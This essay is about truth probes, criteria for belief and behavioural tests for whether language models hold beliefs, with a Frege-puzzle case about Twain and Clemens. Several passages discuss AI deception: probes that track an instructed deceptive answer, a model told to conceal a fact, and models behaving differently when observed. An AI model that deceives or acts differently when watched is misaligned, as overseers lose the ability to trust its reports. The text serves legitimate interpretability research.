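In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. They used about 6,000 labelled statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results.

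Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and then added the word "not". For example, they turned "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often probes on three late layers were right about scientific facts:

| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
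| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated, after training on affirmative statements about other topics | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated, after training on the affirmative versions and on negated statements about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored "not" would have got about 18% of the negated statements right. These probes did better than that but worse than guessing, and further training helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

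Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. They trained a probe on pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If *p*(x) is the probe's output for x, training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *p*(x⁺) − *p*(x⁻))² + min(*p*(x⁺), *p*(x⁻))²

The left-hand term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term is small when one output is close to 0, which prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

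But a probe can achieve this by giving a high output to every statement without "not" and a low output to every statement with it. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probe did roughly this. On the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and it classified only 55.2% of statements correctly. Burns and colleagues' procedure for removing the grammatical difference from the probe's input did not help here.

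Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data would remove the problem entirely. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and most of these are also easy to verify online and widely believed, so a probe could detect either of those properties instead of truth. Requiring consistent probabilities doesn't single out truth either, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both also add up to 1.

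Even an accurate probe might not show what a model believes. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong. You could forecast prices well by reversing them, but your forecasts would not be his beliefs, since he acts on his own predictions. This is why Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's condition that the system itself must use the information the probe extracts.

### Four criteria for belief

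In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria. The more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to treat the state as a belief:

1. *Accuracy*: what researchers read off the state is mostly true, on subjects where they would expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. *Coherence*: the readings roughly obey logic and probability theory, extend to compound sentences, and stay the same when researchers reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
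3. *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
4. *Use*: the model tends to use the state as one uses a belief in determining its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a requirement, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed at their tasks. They also cite Donald Davidson, who argued that we cannot make sense of someone's beliefs unless we take most of them to be true. In principle, it would be enough for the beliefs to be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to test. A drawback of requiring accuracy is that researchers cannot test it on disputed claims, such as that humans have free will, where they might most like to know what a model believes.

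A belief differs from a record mainly in that the model uses it to guide what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. In their example, researchers find the internal state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift it towards falsity, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead. In practice, it is hard to say in advance what a belief should make a model do, because this also depends on the model's goals. For example, true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, who will say different things.

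Whether a model counts as uniform depends partly on the researchers' methods. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense. But researchers could not read those beliefs without knowing where to look for each one. A better theory of where to look could make the same model count as uniform.

### What later probes achieve

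The trouble with "not" now has a plausible explanation. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Bürger and colleagues concluded that models separate true statements from false ones along two directions. One direction separates them regardless of grammar, while the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

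Suppose the general direction contributes 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose the other direction contributes 1.5 for a true affirmative statement and −1.5 for a false one, with the signs reversed for negated statements. Both directions distinguish true from false affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements might add the two. It would then give 2.5 to a true affirmative statement but 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to a true negated one, which it would classify as false. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets researchers isolate the general direction.

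Researchers also disagree about whether truth probes work across different subject matter. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), one group found that the accuracy of probes trained on a single dataset dropped by about 25% on unfamiliar kinds of data, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets worked across tasks. Another group found that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. The paper proposes that models have truth directions of varying generality, including some that work in every domain and others that work in only one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that only more capable models have consistent truth directions, but warns that such probes may not be measuring truth.

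Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They used linear probes both on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on single attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier words. They report these results:

| Criterion | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | strong in large models |
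| Coherence | moderate across models |
| Uniformity | consistent truth directions across domains, after training on varied data |
| Use | steering along the probes' directions reliably changes behaviour |

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take them as evidence that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. The evidence that models use these directions comes from steering, so it doesn't establish what the directions do when no one intervenes on them. It still goes well beyond the probes of 2023, which failed on negated sentences.

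Truth probes cannot be relied on to detect lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a 2025 finding that when researchers explicitly tell a model to deceive, probes track the output the model was told to give rather than the truth.

### One man, two scores

Suppose a probe has done well on all these tests. In Fred's story, where Twain's death is recent news, the probe gives 0.95 for "Twain has died" and 0.20 for "Clemens has died". When a user asks about Sam Clemens, the model answers that he is alive. The numbers are invented, but any probe could give such a pair of scores, and there are at least four ways to interpret them:

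| Diagnosis | What to test next | Did the model lie? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The probe has not found a belief | whether the scores respect negation and the model uses the state | the scores give no reason to think so |
| The model has contradictory beliefs | whether it accepts that Twain is Clemens and reasons accordingly | no clear answer |
| It has two vehicles for one content | whether it can keep two people apart when it has the same information about each | no, if we compare the answer with the right vehicle |
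| It has beliefs with two contents | whether some difference in what it would infer explains the gap | no |

To check whether the probe has found a belief, researchers could test it on negated sentences. If the probe gives 0.20 for "Clemens has died", it should give about 0.80 for "Clemens has not died". If it gives 0.25, it may be responding to the name, perhaps because texts about Clemens seldom mention death. Researchers should also alter the activations and see whether the model changes its advice, such as whether to send his family a letter of condolence. Failing these tests would show only that this probe has not found a belief.

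A contradiction requires more than two conflicting scores, because the model must also take the names to stand for one man. Let *P*(T) be its degree of belief that Twain has died, *P*(C) that Clemens has died, and *P*(I) that Twain is Clemens. If Twain is Clemens, it can't be that one has died and the other hasn't. A coherent thinker therefore satisfies

|*P*(T) − *P*(C)| ≤ 1 − *P*(I)

Here the difference is 0.75, so the scores are coherent only if *P*(I) is at most 0.25. If the probe gives 0.10 for "Twain is Clemens", there is nothing wrong with the model's reasoning. If it gives 0.98, the scores are incoherent, because they should differ by at most 0.02. Even then, the model might be able to state the identity without using it, as sometimes happens in experiments with aliases. Researchers should check whether it transfers other facts from one name to the other before saying it contradicts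 itself.

If the model lacks the information that the two names refer to the same person, stating it in the prompt should bring the scores together. Suppose the model had treated the two deaths as independent, and the prompt adds only that either both have happened or neither has. Before this addition, the probability that both had happened was 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the probability that neither had was 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Both scores should therefore move to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83.

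This test cannot distinguish two vehicles from two contents, because the scores should converge either way. A better test would copy Bob's situation with his two Chomskys by describing two people called "Sam Clemens" in exactly the same terms, in separate passages, and then asking the model how many writers it has read about. If the model can distinguish them, it is hard to see what difference in content could explain this. If it can't, a Fregean can say that the contents were the same, but a vehicle theorist can say that the model used only one vehicle. The experiment could therefore count against the Fregean view, but it could hardly refute the vehicle theory.

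We can judge whether the model lied without settling this dispute. A lie is, roughly, an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose Fred has read about Twain's death but doesn't know that Twain is Sam Clemens. If he tells the grocer that Clemens is alive, he contradicts what he believes about the same man under another name, but he isn't lying. A lie detector that matched answers with beliefs only by their referents would compare the model's answer with the score of 0.95 and wrongly classify the answer as a lie. It should instead use the belief that is coordinated with the answer or, in Fregean terms, has the same sense.

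The score for "Clemens has died" may also be the wrong one to compare with the model's answer. If someone has told the model to conceal Clemens's death, a probe might score that sentence low because the probe tracks the answer the model is about to give. The higher score for "Twain has died" would then be a reason for suspicion, provided that the model knows Twain is Clemens. Researchers therefore need to test whether the model knows this before deciding which score to use.

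### A test that Fred would fail

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion requires a measurement of belief to give the same result for sentences with the same semantic content. Their example is "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which express the same state of affairs. They say the measurement should not depend on superficial features of a sentence.

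If contents are Russellian, "Twain has died" and "Clemens has died" also have the same content. Suppose researchers could apply the probe to Fred after he has read the paper but before he talks to the grocer. The probe would give the two sentences something like 0.95 and 0.20, and under the test this difference would count against treating him as a believer. Yet he has reasoned correctly from everything he has been told, and his two beliefs guide what he feels and does. A system that gave both sentences 0.5 because it knew nothing about the man would do better on this test than Fred.

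The criterion needs a narrower idea of sameness. One option is to require equal readings only where anyone who understands both sentences would see that they must have the same truth value. This requirement applies to the cup and dog examples but not to the Fred example. But it is close to Frege's test for sameness of content and has the same difficulties, including the one raised by Heck's example of a speaker with two symbols for "or".

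Alternatively, researchers could use the inequality above and check only whether the readings fit the system's own degree of belief in the identity. Fred passes, since he thinks it very unlikely that his neighbour is Mark Twain. This test doesn't require a theory of sense. But it won't work for Peter, whose two beliefs about Paderewski involve the same name, unless researchers can separate the two uses in some other way.

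Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that coherence comes in degrees, so a few cases like Fred's would not disqualify a system. That is true if a test includes few pairs of terms for the same thing, but researchers who test rewording with pen names, translations and scientific terms will count every identity a system hasn't learned as a failure of coherence.

### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

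Chalmers wants researchers to go beyond single beliefs and explain what AI systems do in terms of propositional attitudes such as belief and desire, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing either that one should kill humans or that one shouldn't. Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

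Chalmers's central challenge is to build a system that lists another system's attitudes as they change over time, which he calls thought logging. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a degree of belief of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. He suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes. Ideally, the log would also link each attitude to the system's reasons for it and to the mechanism that produced it.

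No existing method comes close to this. Ordinary probes need a separate classifier for each proposition, and sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Models that reason in words before answering produce something that looks like a log, but the reasons they state are often not the ones that led to the answer. Researchers can check these statements against behaviour. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, for instance, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two options with graded attributes and look at which attribute the models name as most important.

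Chalmers takes a format for log entries from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man named Karl from a complete physical description of him. Each entry gives the attitude, its degree, the time, and a sentence expressing the proposition in either Karl's language or ours. Frege's puzzle bears on how finely the log must distinguish propositions.

If the log identifies propositions only by the things they are about, it will contain two entries for the same proposition, one with a degree of 0.95 and the other with 0.20. Nobody could predict from this what the model will say about Clemens. If the log uses sentences, the entries for "Twain has died" and "Clemens has died" stay apart, but Peter's two beliefs about Paderewski do not. A log with markers like Kamp's would avoid both problems:

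- *m*₁: named "Twain", refers to Samuel Clemens
- *m*₂: named "Clemens", refers to Samuel Clemens
- Judge (0.95): *m*₁ has died
- Judge (0.20): *m*₂ has died
- Judge (0.10): *m*₁ is *m*₂

The markers show which entries are coordinated, so a reader can follow the model's reasoning from one entry to the next. The log must also give the referents. If Lex Luthor's log recorded only that he wanted to destroy *m*₁ and *m*₂, we could not tell that both goals threatened the same man.

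If content depends on a system's environment, as Putnam argued, researchers can't determine all of it from the system's internal states. Chalmers suggests that they could log narrow content instead, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". This would usually separate Twain from Clemens, since the model associates different descriptions with the two names, but the log would still need markers to separate Bob's two Chomskys.

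Chalmers allows the log to contain generalised propositional attitudes, so logging can begin before we know whether models have minds. Even a thermostat could have such attitudes, since it represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. Including them makes the log useful sooner, but it postpones the question of what makes a state a belief.

### Judging belief by behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them, so on their view vehicles hardly matter. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a simpler behavioural definition from Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text "of similar content consistent with P", when asked about P. Even this definition depends on how finely we divide contents,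 because we need to know whether "Clemens has died" is similar enough in content to "Twain has died".

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well models' beliefs predict their behavior. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. In three, they asked how probable something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet.

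They then assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and β*ⱼ* is positive. A higher degree of belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* determine how high *z* must be for "yes" to become the likelier answer, and how sharp the change is.

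Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers instead of the single number *z* brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the *z* inferred from all the other answers.

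Smolin and Wilder asked some questions in two versions that are equivalent for anyone who wants the best expected result. For example, one version offered a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't, which is worth taking if the event's probability is above one third. The other version told models to act if the probability was above one third. Weaker models often used different thresholds for the two versions, but this effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined for it. Greater size alone may not bring such consistency. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it does not, but that further training on code and mathematics makes a model's beliefs more consistent.

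Smolin and Wilder's method could detect a Frege case. Suppose they asked a model eight questions about whether Twain had died and eight about whether Clemens had. If the model were in Fred's position, predicting both sets of answers would take two values of *z*, one for each name. So even an interpretationist who considers only Fred's behavior has to distinguish either two contents or two uncoordinated beliefs, because she can't describe him with a single degree of belief about whether this man has died.

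They also found that the probabilities a model gives can differ between runs. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. To judge whether an answer was a lie, we should therefore compare it with what the model believed in the same conversation, not just with what other copies of the model tend to say.

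Friedman and Duede give an argument for starting with behaviour. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. For example, a lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what people accept varies with what is at stake. But both guide action and can be fairly coherent, so a state could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and still be a mere acceptance. To tell which it is, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does.

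Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary a model's instructions, prompts, tools and record of the conversation before deciding what to look for inside it. They support this with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish produce electric fields, which they use to find objects in the dark. For a long time, researchers studied the fish by applying signals that covered the whole body. The researchers realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

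Neither paper claims that behaviour settles what belief is. Friedman and Duede think we can answer many practical questions about models without deciding whether they have mental states. Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Internal states that guide action

According to Friedman and Duede, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take a middle position in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They consider whether a model's internal states carry information about the world and whether these states are connected to action in the right way. On the first question, they argue that models have internal representations on various theories of representation. On the second, they find the recent evidence unclear. If they are right, a model might have a vehicle with the content that Twain has died but not believe that he has.

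Goldstein and Levinstein think that looking inside models has an advantage, because we have much less behavioural evidence about them than about people but have "perfect internal access" to them. Levinstein and Herrmann had made a similar point in 2023. A model can base its response on anything in the prompt, so no prompt can reveal what it "really" thinks. If a model answered deceptively in every test, a researcher who relied only on its behaviour would attribute the wrong beliefs to it.

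Behavioural evidence has become less scarce since then, because models now use search engines, write and run code, and send emails. Friedman and Duede count all of this as behaviour. They admit that a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being observed, which is a problem for any behavioural test. On the other hand, researchers can read every number in a network and still not know which ones matter, as the search for a representation of the board in Othello-GPT showed.

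The two kinds of evidence can complement each other. To test whether a model believes or merely accepts that Twain has died, researchers could keep the model's evidence the same, raise the stakes of being wrong, and see whether both its decisions and its probe score change. A rational believer may demand more certainty before acting when more is at stake, so a change in decisions alone would do little to distinguish belief from acceptance. If the score changed too, acceptance would be the better explanation. Friedman and Duede consider current probes far too coarse for this test and regard designing suitable data as a research task in itself.
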